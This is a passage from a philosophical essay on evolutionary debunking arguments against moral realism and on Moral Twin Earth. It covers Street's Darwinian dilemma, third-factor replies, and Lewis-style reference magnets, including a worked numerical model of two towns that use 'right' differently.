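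The length of the list also doesn't affect how much we should trust any single belief on it. If coin flips settled the answers, each has an even chance of being right, whether the list has two entries or two thousand. Someone who learns that a coin settled her opinion on just one question has no reason to hold that opinion. A longer list only makes it more likely that she is wrong somewhere, which most realists would admit anyway.

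### The Darwinian dilemma

Street's own argument is about values in general, including what is worthwhile as well as what is morally right. She argues against realism, which she defines as the view that some truths about value hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, such as desires, feelings of approval and judgments about reasons.

Street begins by claiming that natural selection has had a tremendous influence on what people value. A creature that saw the danger of an act as a reason to do it would run off cliffs, and one that saw kinship as a reason to attack would kill its own young. Chimpanzees seem to feel some pull towards helping those who have groomed them or shared food. She thinks selection acted on basic tendencies to feel that something is called for, which then, along with culture and reflection, shaped people's judgments. She doesn't think anyone inherits a judgment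 such as "one ought to return favours". She admits that the details are speculative.

A realist has to say whether these evolutionary pressures had anything to do with the truth about value. If they did not, Street argues, people could have reached the truth only by luck, as a boat steered by the wind and tides could reach Bermuda only by luck. There is a "huge universe" of other judgments they could have ended up with. Street argues that reflection does not solve this problem, because people can test their values only against their other values. If most of the values they start with are wrong, then most of the values they test against are wrong too.

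Suppose instead that there is a link, because ancestors who could recognise truths about value had more surviving descendants. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis. Its rival, the adaptive link account, is that certain judgments spread because they made people act in ways that helped them reproduce. Parents who thought they should care for their children left more descendants because they cared for them, whether or not the thought was true.

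Street thinks the adaptive link account is clearly better. It is simpler, because it needs no independent truths about value. It also explains why people tend to favour their own group over outsiders. A realist who considers this bias mistaken cannot say that people evolved it because it is true. Beliefs about fires and predators are different. To explain why it helped our ancestors to notice fires, we have to mention that there were fires and they burned people.

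### Where complexity strengthens the dilemma

If a realist denies any link between evolution and moral truth, complexity makes it less plausible that we got morality right by luck, at least on the assumptions of the coin-flip calculation. Complexity can also weaken the tracking account. Street says human values appear to be a "disparate mishmash" of concerns about ourselves, our families, strangers and other forms of life. Reproductive success explains much of this list at once, while a realist who says that each item is true has to explain them one by one. If all the items followed from a single moral principle, the realist would have a unifying explanation too.

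Complexity matters most for the reply that moral knowledge is a by-product of some other ability, as astrophysics is a by-product of general intelligence. Street answers that grasping independent truths about value would take a sophisticated, specialised capacity, and that such capacities, like the human eye, do not appear by accident.

Her answer is much stronger if moral truth is complex. General intelligence might be enough to find morality's simple core, if it had one, as it is for astrophysics, but it would not be enough to find a long list of unrelated moral truths. A realist could still say that people learn each truth by reflecting on cases, as Ross thought, but would then have to explain why reflection leads to the truth.

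The dilemma does not depend on complexity, however, because Street applies it to a belief that can be stated in a few words: a person's pain gives that person a reason to avoid it. Evolution easily explains this belief, since a creature that enjoyed injury would leave few descendants.

Street asks what realists mean by "pain". If they mean a kind of sensation that someone could in principle enjoy, it would be a striking coincidence that nearly everyone dislikes exactly the sensations that are bad independently of anyone's attitudes. A patient who came to enjoy the sensation because of a new drug would also be making a mistake, which Street finds implausible. If realists instead mean a sensation that the sufferer dislikes by definition, then its badness depends on an attitude.

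Many realists would accept the second definition and deny that it undermines their view. They think truths about value don't depend on what people believe or judge, but can depend on the feelings that make an experience unpleasant. This seems a fair reply about pain, though it would not explain how people know that breaking promises is wrong. Either way, the dispute is about a truth that can be stated in one short sentence.

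### Third-factor replies

Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, agrees that realists have to explain why people's beliefs about value match the truth. He answers that evolution gave people beliefs that favour survival, such as the belief that they should feed their children. Because survival is at least usually good, these beliefs are often true, even though their truth did not cause them. Philosophers call this a third-factor account because a third thing, in this case what promotes survival, explains both the belief and the moral truth.

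Erik Wielenberg uses a different third factor, which Moral Apologetics' *Wielenberg on Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* identifies as a set of evolved cognitive faculties, such as reason. On his view, the ability to reason gives creatures moral rights and also leads them to believe that they have rights.

In the example with 20 questions, suppose the goodness of survival settles 12 of the answers, and evolution gets all 12 right if survival is good. Then only that assumption and the other eight answers have to be right by luck, so the chance of a perfect score is 1 in 2^9, or 1 in 512. If there were 100 questions and survival still settled only 12, the assumption and 88 answers would have to be right by luck. Bhogal notes in *What's the Coincidence in Debunking?* that Enoch's explanation covers only beliefs connected with survival, although other philosophers have proposed third factors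 that cover more. Complexity is a difficulty for these accounts because a morality with many unrelated parts may need many third factors.

Street objects that the reply assumes what is in doubt, since the belief that survival is good is itself a product of evolution. Derek Parfit thought that this kind of objection is too demanding. He compared it to requiring someone to show that a clock is right without assuming anything about the time, which nobody could do even if the clock were right. The comparison is less reassuring if we have reason to believe that nothing made our moral beliefs match the moral truth, as if nobody had ever set the clock.

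Bhogal allows realists to assume that their beliefs are true while they look for an explanation, but argues that a common explanation doesn't always remove a coincidence. Suppose two people in different houses each toss a fair coin every day, and the results always match. The Big Bang is a common cause of all the tosses, yet the match is still a coincidence. But suppose a woman says she plans to go to a concert, and the next evening her friend correctly believes she is there. The woman's plan explains both why she is there and why her friend believes it, so there is no coincidence.

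Bhogal thinks third-factor accounts are more like the coins than the concert. This seems partly right, because evolution would have led people to value survival whether or not survival was good. Many realists reply that basic moral truths hold in every possible world, so survival could not have been worthless and there was never a risk of a mismatch. But one can still ask why evolution happened to lead people to value something necessarily good rather than something necessarily worthless. Third-factor accounts leave fewer matches to explain, but they still leave some explaining to do.

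### Is it like a lottery?

In later work, Street compared realists who accept that they are lucky to people whose only reason for claiming to have won a lottery is that they entered it. Hopster (2019) argues in *Striking coincidences* that the force of this comparison depends on the reference class, the range of values that people could have had.

The choice of reference class affects how surprising a coincidence is. On the day in 2013 when Pope Benedict XVI announced his resignation, lightning struck St Peter's Basilica. The strike looks like a sign if we consider it alone, but less remarkable once we learn that lightning flashes about 40 times a second around the world, so some of it is bound to strike at a moment that seems meaningful.

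Similarly, if humans could have ended up screaming at everything purple, the odds against their actual values are enormous. But if any species that lives in groups would answer 15 of our 20 questions as we do, only five are open, and the odds against our particular answers are just 31 to 1. Even then, the values that every social species shared could all be false. As Hopster says, realists who want to narrow the range of values we could have had also need to explain how our values are connected with the truth. He concludes that the puzzle threatens some kinds of realism and not others, and that Enoch's account does not solve it.

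The comparison with a lottery also assumes equal odds. In a real lottery, the draw makes every ticket equally likely to win. No draw decided whether pain is bad, and realists can think it far more likely from the start that pain is bad than that it is good. Street could answer that evolution produced this confidence too. That is true, but it doesn't follow that we should treat the odds as equal, which is also a strong assumption.

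Being lucky enough to have a good method is also different from guessing correctly by luck. A woman whose parents left a cult just before she was born is lucky to have learned to weigh evidence, but her beliefs about medicine are not lucky guesses. A realist can coherently say that humans were likewise lucky to evolve into good judges of value, but this is not independent evidence that they did.

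### Whether the argument proves too much

If evolution undermines beliefs about what people have reason to do, it may also undermine beliefs about what they have reason to believe. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a set of lecture notes, describes this as a common response to Street. Many people who could accept that reasons for action depend on our attitudes find it absurd that reasons for belief do. If they did, whether fossils are a reason to believe in dinosaurs would depend on our attitudes.

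Street accepts much of this, since she thinks the dilemma extends to reasons for belief. That makes her position consistent but harder to accept, because her case against the tracking account relies on scientific standards such as simplicity. She suggests that aliens with completely different values could reach her conclusion from the same considerations. But she must assume that the aliens share our standards for belief, and she admits that this complicates her reply.

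The argument is also a problem for people who want to use evolution to discredit only some values. A hedonist might say that loyalty and fairness are only evolved prejudices, and that discarding them leaves a simple morality of pleasure and pain. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, argues that such selective uses are incompatible with the argument against all beliefs about value. Evolution explains the dislike of pain at least as well as it explains loyalty, so a hedonist would need some other reason to keep treating pain as bad.

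### Gloor on irreducible reasons

Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of essays on moral anti-realism, uses evolution as part of a wider argument against irreducible normativity. This is the idea that there are facts about what people have reason to do that go beyond their desires and ideals and cannot be defined in other terms. Parfit held this view, and gave the example that we always have a reason to want to avoid agony.

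Gloor thinks evolution could have made people feel that such facts exist whether or not they do, but does not consider this decisive. Gloor's more distinctive argument is about meaning. It imagines "super-reasons", about which we know only that they make certain acts things we ought to do. For all we know, there is a super-reason to clap three times every Friday, and it is hard to see why anyone should care about super-reasons.

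Realists will say that by irreducible reasons they mean something more familiar, such as the reason to avoid agony. But almost everyone already wants to avoid agony, so the example doesn't show how irreducible reasons go beyond what people want, or which side they favour in a dispute about abortion. Gloor concludes that the idea has no definite meaning until realists supply a moral theory, or at least enough to derive one.

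Gloor contrasts this with the formula H₂O. Someone who knows a little chemistry can use the formula to work out that snow and steam are water and that dry ice is not. Gloor doesn't rely on complexity, but it would strengthen the argument. A few clear examples might identify morality if it had a simple structure, but if it has none, the same examples are compatible with a vast number of different moralities.

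However, people talked about water for thousands of years before anyone knew its formula. They could do so because they drank it and washed in it. As most of their defenders describe them, irreducible truths about reasons do not affect anyone in this way, so it would be puzzling how we manage to talk about them even if there were only one such truth.

Gloor does not extend the evolutionary argument to naturalism, which identifies goodness with some natural fact such as the satisfaction of preferences. It is easy to see why valuing such things would have helped our ancestors. Street disagrees, arguing that naturalists have to use their evolved values to decide which natural fact to identify with goodness, so the dilemma arises again for that decision.

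Gloor also thinks that people lose little by giving up irreducible reasons. Peter Singer argued that anyone who would save a child drowning nearby should also help children in distant countries. His argument can still move people who want to be the kind of person who saves a child. But Gloor admits that others may make outrageous choices without erring by their own standards.

Philosophers still debate whether the moral truths realists believe in would help us decide what to do. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, argues that even if people know many mind-independent moral truths, knowing what they ought to do does not settle what to do. For example, if we learned of a super-reason to clap on Fridays, we would still have to decide whether to clap.

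### Scepticism, constructivism or relativism

Even if the replies fail and nothing connects our values with moral truths that are independent of us, no particular view of morality follows without another premise.

Shafer-Landau (2012), in *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge*, defines moral realism as the view that moral judgments express beliefs, and that some of these beliefs are true independently of anyone's attitudes, even those of idealised people. A sceptic can accept that there are such truths and deny only that we know them. To deny this knowledge, the sceptic needs the further premise that we should give up a belief when we learn that nothing connects it with the truth. Similarly, a man in a windowless room who guesses that it is raining doesn't know whether it is, even though there is a fact about the weather.

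Street finds scepticism about all values far-fetched. She assumes that we know a good deal about what is valuable, and so rejects the claim that truths about value are independent of our attitudes. She illustrates her alternative with constructivism, on which something is a reason for a person if that person would judge it to be one in reflective equilibrium. On this view, evolution helped to shape people's attitudes, and the truth about their reasons depends on those attitudes, so the match between the two is no coincidence. People can still be wrong. A man who thinks he has reason to treat outsiders worse is mistaken if he would give up that judgment after comparing it with his other values.

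Even philosophers who accept her account of evolution disagree about this step. Berker (2014), in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, argues that evolutionary influences on our judgments are mostly not evidence about what ultimately makes things right or valuable.

Relativism requires both constructivism, or some similar view, and the premise that people's considered values differ. Harman's definition requires two people who are subject to different moral demands. If reflection led everyone to the same values, constructivism would still make moral truth depend on attitudes, but it would not subject any two people to different demands. Street's formula refers to each person's own attitudes, so it allows for relativism but doesn't show that any two people's reasons actually differ in this way.

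Complexity gives this premise some support. Suppose that after full reflection, two people have a 95 per cent chance of agreeing on each of 20 independent questions. They then have about a 36 per cent chance of agreeing on all 20. On average, though, they would agree on 19, so the relativism that follows might be limited. Simple values can also differ completely, as when one person values only pleasure and another only knowledge.

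Differences in moral beliefs don't establish relativism without the premise that moral truth depends on attitudes. Two people can have different considered beliefs about whether a distant planet has oceans, and at least one of them is wrong. *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?* (Enoch, 2008) examines several arguments from disagreement and finds that some fail outright, while others raise challenges that realists may be able to meet.

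The fact that our values are contingent does not imply relativism. If humans had evolved like lions, they might have approved of killing stepchildren. A realist can say that they would have been wrong, and a sceptic can say that we cannot know whether they or we would have been right. Only someone who thinks that moral truth depends on attitudes has to say that killing stepchildren might have been right for them. Even that would not make it right for anyone now, because there need not be any actual society with those values.

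The coincidence argument doesn't depend on values being contingent either. If every possible evolutionary history had led to the same values, realists would still have to explain why those values were true. But no one would then have different values for relativism to apply to, except perhaps an imaginary species such as the pebble-sorters.

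## Two communities that use "right" differently: Moral Twin Earth

So far, the length of morality's description has been at most indirect evidence that moral truth is relative. But on one well-known theory of meaning, the length of a property's definition helps determine which property a word refers to. If rightness has a very long definition, "right" might then refer to different properties in different communities, and the truth about right and wrong would depend on which community's language people were speaking. This is probably the best argument from length to relativism, although its parts come from philosophers who were arguing about other things.

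### From "water" to "right"

In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like Earth except that its lakes and taps contain a different substance, XYZ, which looks and behaves like H₂O and which the people there call "water". Most philosophers agree with Putnam that their word refers to XYZ and ours to H₂O. If an Earthling said that a Twin Earth lake contained no water, she would not be contradicting the locals. Causal theories of reference explain this: a word refers to whatever its use is causally linked to in the appropriate way.

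Richard Boyd applied a causal theory to moral words to defend a naturalist form of moral realism. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised Moral Twin Earth as an objection, in papers including *Troubles on moral twin earth* (1992). *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* (Väyrynen 2018) imagines two planets where people use "good" and "right" to evaluate actions, normally act on these judgments, and regard them as especially important in deciding what to do. But Earthlings call an option good if it maximises overall happiness, while their twins call it good if they could will it as a universal law. If killing one innocent person would save many lives, an Earthling would say that the killing was good, and a twin would deny that it was good.

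If a different property regulates each community's use of the word, a causal theory implies that these two people aren't contradicting each other, just as the people who seem to disagree about water in the lake aren't. Horgan and Timmons think the two clearly are contradicting each other, so they conclude that the theory is wrong about moral words.

A relativist could instead keep the theory and conclude that both people speak truly. The relativist would then have to explain why they seem to disagree. Perhaps they are in conflict without contradicting each other, as when a man says "Let's go to the beach" and his wife says "Let's go to the cinema". Merli's *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) makes a related proposal on behalf of naturalists, that moral judgments state facts but the last "ought" before an action expresses an attitude. The two communities would then still be in conflict over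 what to do.

Relativism also requires more than a difference in meaning. British and American cooks mean different things by "biscuit", but that doesn't imply relativism about biscuits. A relativist has to add that neither community's standard is uniquely correct. Yudkowsky and his critics disagreed about this same claim in the case of the pebble-sorters.

### Lewis on naturalness

The philosopher David Lewis connected reference with length, though he was not writing about ethics. In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), he answered a different argument of Putnam's, which starts from how easy it is to interpret people's words so that what they say is true. If "Paris" referred to Rome and "is in France" meant "is in Italy", "Paris is in France" would still be true. Someone could reinterpret all our words together this way to make any consistent theory true, as long as the world contained enough things.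 If nothing ruled out such interpretations, a consistent theory could hardly ever be false. Lewis found this incredible and concluded that something besides the truth of what we say must limit what our words refer to.

He suggested that the limit comes from the things we refer to. In an earlier paper, *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he had counted any class of things, however miscellaneous, as a property. There are so many of these properties that we can specify only an infinitesimal minority of them in English. A few are natural, meaning that things that share them resemble one another and that having them affects what a thing can cause.

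Naturalness comes in degrees. Lewis ranks these classes from most to least natural: the silver things, the metal things, the green things, and the "grue" things, which are green if first observed before a certain date and blue if first observed afterwards. The more natural a property is, the easier it is to refer to, so philosophers often call natural properties reference magnets. The correct interpretation of a language strikes the best balance between choosing natural properties and making what its speakers say true.

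Lewis thinks the most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. Length matters because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* puts his view, one property is more natural than another if it has a shorter and less complex definition in terms of these perfectly natural properties. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* gives the example of having both positive charge and a mass of one kilogram. If each of these is perfectly natural, the combination is only slightly less so. Lewis says that cats, pencils and puddles need long chains of definitions, and that utterly miscellaneous classes need far longer ones.

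Now suppose that rightness has a very long definition. Many similar properties will have definitions of about the same length, and some will differ from rightness over only a few acts. These properties will all be about equally natural, so in each community "right" will refer to whichever one best fits how its members use the word. Two communities that use the word differently will then refer to different properties, and what each says will mostly be true.

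### Two long definitions and a short one

A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. The people of two towns, East and West, have each sorted the same 1,000 acts into right and not right. The word "right" could refer to any of three properties. Two of them, E and W, have definitions of 500,000 bits, about half the length of *Romeo and Juliet*. The third, S, has a definition of 500 bits. Lewis gives no formula for the balance, but suppose that each property's score is

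score = number of the town's verdicts that come out true − c × (length in bits / 100,000),

where c is the cost of length. The word refers to the property with the highest score.

| Property | True verdicts, East | True verdicts, West | Scores if c = 10 (East, West) | Scores if c = 50 (East, West) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E (500,000 bits) | 980 | 900 | 930, 850 | 730, 650 |
| W (500,000 bits) | 900 | 980 | 850, 930 | 650, 730 |
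| S (500 bits) | 800 | 800 | 800, 800 | 800, 800 |

If the penalty for length is small (c = 10), "right" refers to E in East and to W in West. When an act has E but not W, an Easterner who calls it right and a Westerner who denies it both speak truly, as the relativist wants.

If length is penalized more heavily (c = 50), the word refers to S in both towns. They are then talking about the same thing, but each town is wrong about a fifth of the acts. The change happens when c is about 36. Lewis says the trade-off between fit and naturalness is vague, so near that point there may be no definite answer about which property the word refers to.

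The result changes if the definitions of E and W are as short as that of S. The penalty for length is then the same for all three properties, so the two towns refer to different properties however high c is. Moralities that anyone could memorise would therefore be relative to a language, and more securely so than the long ones.

Suppose instead that E still takes 500,000 bits to describe but W takes 1,500,000. If c is 10, W's score in West falls to 830, below E's 850, so "right" refers to E in both towns. They share one moral standard, and a Westerner who departs from it is mistaken, although neither town could state it in a few sentences.

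In this model, two communities that use "right" differently refer to the same property if one candidate has a sufficiently shorter definition than its rivals. Otherwise, each community refers to whatever property fits its own usage. The absolute length of the definitions does not matter. The two standards in Horgan and Timmons's Moral Twin Earth case, maximising happiness and willing a universal law, are both concise.

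A relativist could reply that long definitions have more close variants. Changing one clause of a 500,000-bit definition usually has little effect on its length, whereas most changes to a one-line rule make it fit people's usage badly. This seems right, and it makes length relevant to the argument. But close variants agree about nearly all acts, so the relativism would be limited to the few on which they differ. The communities could differ more widely only if they used "right" in very different ways, and they could do that with simple standards too.

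### Length in the language of physics

The argument also depends on measuring length in fundamental physical terms. By this measure, "Produce as much happiness as possible" is long, because someone would have to define happiness in terms of mass, charge and so on. The argument therefore does not rely on the familiar premise that nobody can state morality in a few sentences, and even a utilitarian with a six-word rule could face the same problem.

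Every moral rule would share much of this extra length, since nearly all of them mention people and harm to them. Adding ten million bits to each of the three definitions in the example would lower all the scores equally and change none of the results.

Many ordinary words have very long physical definitions too. Suppose one town counts Scottish wildcats as cats and another does not. The towns may mean slightly different things by "cat", but it doesn't follow that zoology is relative. If right acts are shapeless, the physical definition of "right" might be little more than a list, but that would only make it an extreme case of these long definitions.

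Lewis's theory has an answer to the problem that length depends on language, because physics is supposed to supply the correct vocabulary. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Natural Properties* points out that even with a fixed vocabulary, how natural a property ranks may change considerably depending on how complex terms are built from simple ones. The philosopher Theodore Sider suggests that an adequate account of naturalness will need factors besides length, such as whether a property appears in simple and strong generalisations. If so, a property with a long definition might still be quite natural.

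Lewis may not have held the theory of reference that the argument needs. Weatherson, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, argues against the orthodox interpretation, which attributes that theory to Lewis. J. Robert G. Williams (2018), in *Normative Reference Magnets*, calls the interpretation "folklore" and attributes a different theory to him. A relativist could defend the folklore theory whether or not Lewis believed it, but would need to show that it is correct.

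### Properties that are basic in ethics

Some philosophers keep the idea of reference magnets but stop using physics to measure naturalness. Mark van Roojen proposed in 2006 that naturalness depends on the discipline. The properties most natural for physics may not be the most natural for biology, and the words people use in ethics would tend to refer to the properties that are natural for ethics. The length of a property's definition in terms of particles would then not matter.

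Laura and François Schroeter object that whether someone is engaged in ethics depends on what they are thinking about. A theory meant to explain what people's thoughts are about therefore cannot take for granted who is engaged in ethics.

Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson avoid the problem by treating some properties as natural regardless of what anyone is doing. They propose that the basic properties of any serious science are perfectly natural, and they count moral theory as a serious science. Moral permissibility would then be as natural as mass. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that non-naturalists may also hold that goodness or permissibility is perfectly natural in Lewis's sense. Rightness would then have a one-word definition, as it does in a programming language with the command RIGHT, but the definition would be short because of what the world is like, not because someone added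 a word to a language.

In the two-town example, suppose that E is basic in this way, so that its length barely lowers its score. In West, E then scores 900 and W scores 980 − 5c, so the word refers to E in both towns as long as c is more than 16. The Westerners' usage fits W better, but E's naturalness outweighs the difference.

The Schroeters also warn that this won't help if many rival properties are equally natural. Williams develops the point with a community of egoists, who believe that the right act for each person is the one that best serves that person's interests. Maximising self-interest might be a basic property in economics or psychology. It would then be as natural as moral permissibility and would fit the egoists' judgments better, so their word "right" would refer to it. Their claim that a selfish act is right would then be true, although the theory was supposed to show that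 they were mistaken.

Dunaway and McPherson could deny that self-interest is basic to any science. But Williams points out that the same problem arises for any perfectly natural property of actions that some community could mistake for rightness. It is hard to see how to exclude every such property. The egoists' standard causes trouble because it is as natural as the moral one, and both would have very short definitions.

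### Blame as a guide to meaning

Williams's own solution relies on radical interpretation rather than on the length of definitions. Radical interpretation is the view that the correct account of what people think is the one that makes the best sense of how they act, given their experiences. For Williams, making sense of people means interpreting them as being as reasonable as possible, that is, as responding to the reasons they actually have.

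Suppose that Sally has a concept, which we can call X, and that it is linked to blame:

- if she judges that someone's act is X, she blames that person unless there is an excuse;
- if she judges that the act is not X, she doesn't blame them.

Sally judges that Harry's cheating in an exam was X and that his tactical voting was not. She is a utilitarian, but in this example utilitarianism is false and acts are wrong when they violate Kant's categorical imperative.

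If X meant "fails to maximise happiness", Sally would be blaming people directly for something that does not deserve blame. If it meant "deceives someone out of self-interest", she could reasonably blame Harry for cheating, but not excuse his voting just because it wasn't X, since an act can be wrong without being deceptive. Only "wrong" makes it reasonable both to blame people for acts that are X and to excuse acts that aren't, so that is what X means. The same reasoning applies to anyone whose concept has this link to blame, so Kantians and utilitarians can disagree about what is wrong while thinking about the same thing.

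Williams discusses the solution's limits. Another woman, Suzy, has the same link to blame but also treats "this fails to maximise happiness" as an immediate and unquestionable reason to judge that an act is X. Unlike Sally, who reached her utilitarianism by considering cases and arguing with friends, Suzy didn't reason her way to hers. No interpretation makes all of Suzy's habits reasonable, so her concept may not definitely refer to wrongness. Williams accepts this and restricts the claim to people in whom the link to blame is decisive.

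A harder case is Sarpek, a Klingon whose code values personal honour and condemns mercy, and who blames a woman, Theresa, for being kind. Williams leaves open whether Sarpek's judgments are reasonable given his upbringing, and allows that Sarpek would be like Suzy on one description of the case.

A theory of interpretation can plausibly aim to interpret people as reasonable, but its results depend on what reasons people have. Williams assumes that everyone has the same reasons to blame people for wrongdoing, whatever their aims. Boyd and Peter Railton think moral reasons depend on aims that are deeply rooted in human nature. Williams says that on their view, his argument would show only that people with those aims are talking about the same thing when they use "wrong". Harman thinks that people's reasons can differ "all the way down", and a relativist who agreed with him could use Williams's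 theory to argue that two communities mean different things by "wrong". This relativist and Williams would disagree about whether everyone has the same reasons for blame, and the length of a definition of wrongness would not affect that dispute.

### Väyrynen's escape

Väyrynen argues that Boyd's theory never had the problem that Horgan and Timmons described. On that theory, a word refers to a property only if the two are causally linked and the link tends, over time, to make what people say about the property approximately true. Roughly, "good" refers to moral goodness only if at least some people are fairly capable of finding out about goodness and their use of the word reflects this.

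If the two communities on Moral Twin Earth come to agree as they go on reasoning, and not by chance, the best explanation is that they were talking about the same property all along and had rival theories of it. Boyd interprets the history of opinion about slavery and the divine right of kings this way, and attributes the earlier disagreement partly to self-interest and other biases.

Väyrynen argues that if the communities never converge, even without bias, some other difference must explain why. The word "right" may play a different role in their lives, one community may have started with beliefs too far from the truth, or one may be using unreliable methods. But Horgan and Timmons's verdict that both communities mean the same thing was persuasive because the communities seemed alike in these respects. Once we add such a difference, the verdict is no longer clear, so it is not a serious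 problem that Boyd's theory allows the word to refer to different properties.

This is a good defence of Boyd, but a weaker answer to relativism. A relativist can accept that communities that would never converge are talking about different things, and add that each is getting closer to the truth by its own standard. Väyrynen relies on the realist's assumption that at most one of them is approaching the truth about moral goodness, which the relativist denies.

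The length of morality's description could matter indirectly. If morality consists of many unrelated parts, a community that corrects its mistake about slavery may learn little about animals or inheritance, so two communities might take longer to agree. But on Boyd's theory, they could still have been talking about the same property from the start.

### Eklund's alternative concepts

Matti Eklund has raised a worry that would remain even if philosophers agreed about what "right" refers to. Suppose another community has a word, "right*", that guides its members' actions exactly as "right" guides ours but applies to different acts. If we ask which word we ought to live by, we are using our own concept of "ought". The other community would ask using its own "ought*", and the answer may be the opposite. It is hard even to state the question in terms that don't favour one side.

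Many realists want to say that reality itself favours some ways of acting over others, a view that Eklund calls ardent realism. Facts about what is right do not seem to be enough for this, because there would also be facts about what is right*. One solution is that a concept's role in guiding action determines what it refers to. "Right*" would then refer to the same acts as "right", so the supposed alternative would be impossible. Williams's theory has a similar result for concepts linked to blame. Eklund is attracted to ardent realism, but doesn't commit himself to this account of reference.

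Clarke-Doane illustrates the difficulty with a visitor to Moral Twin Earth who knows both what is right in our sense and what is right in the twins' sense. She would still have to decide which set of truths to consult. She would face the same choice even if she could state each community's standard in a single sentence.
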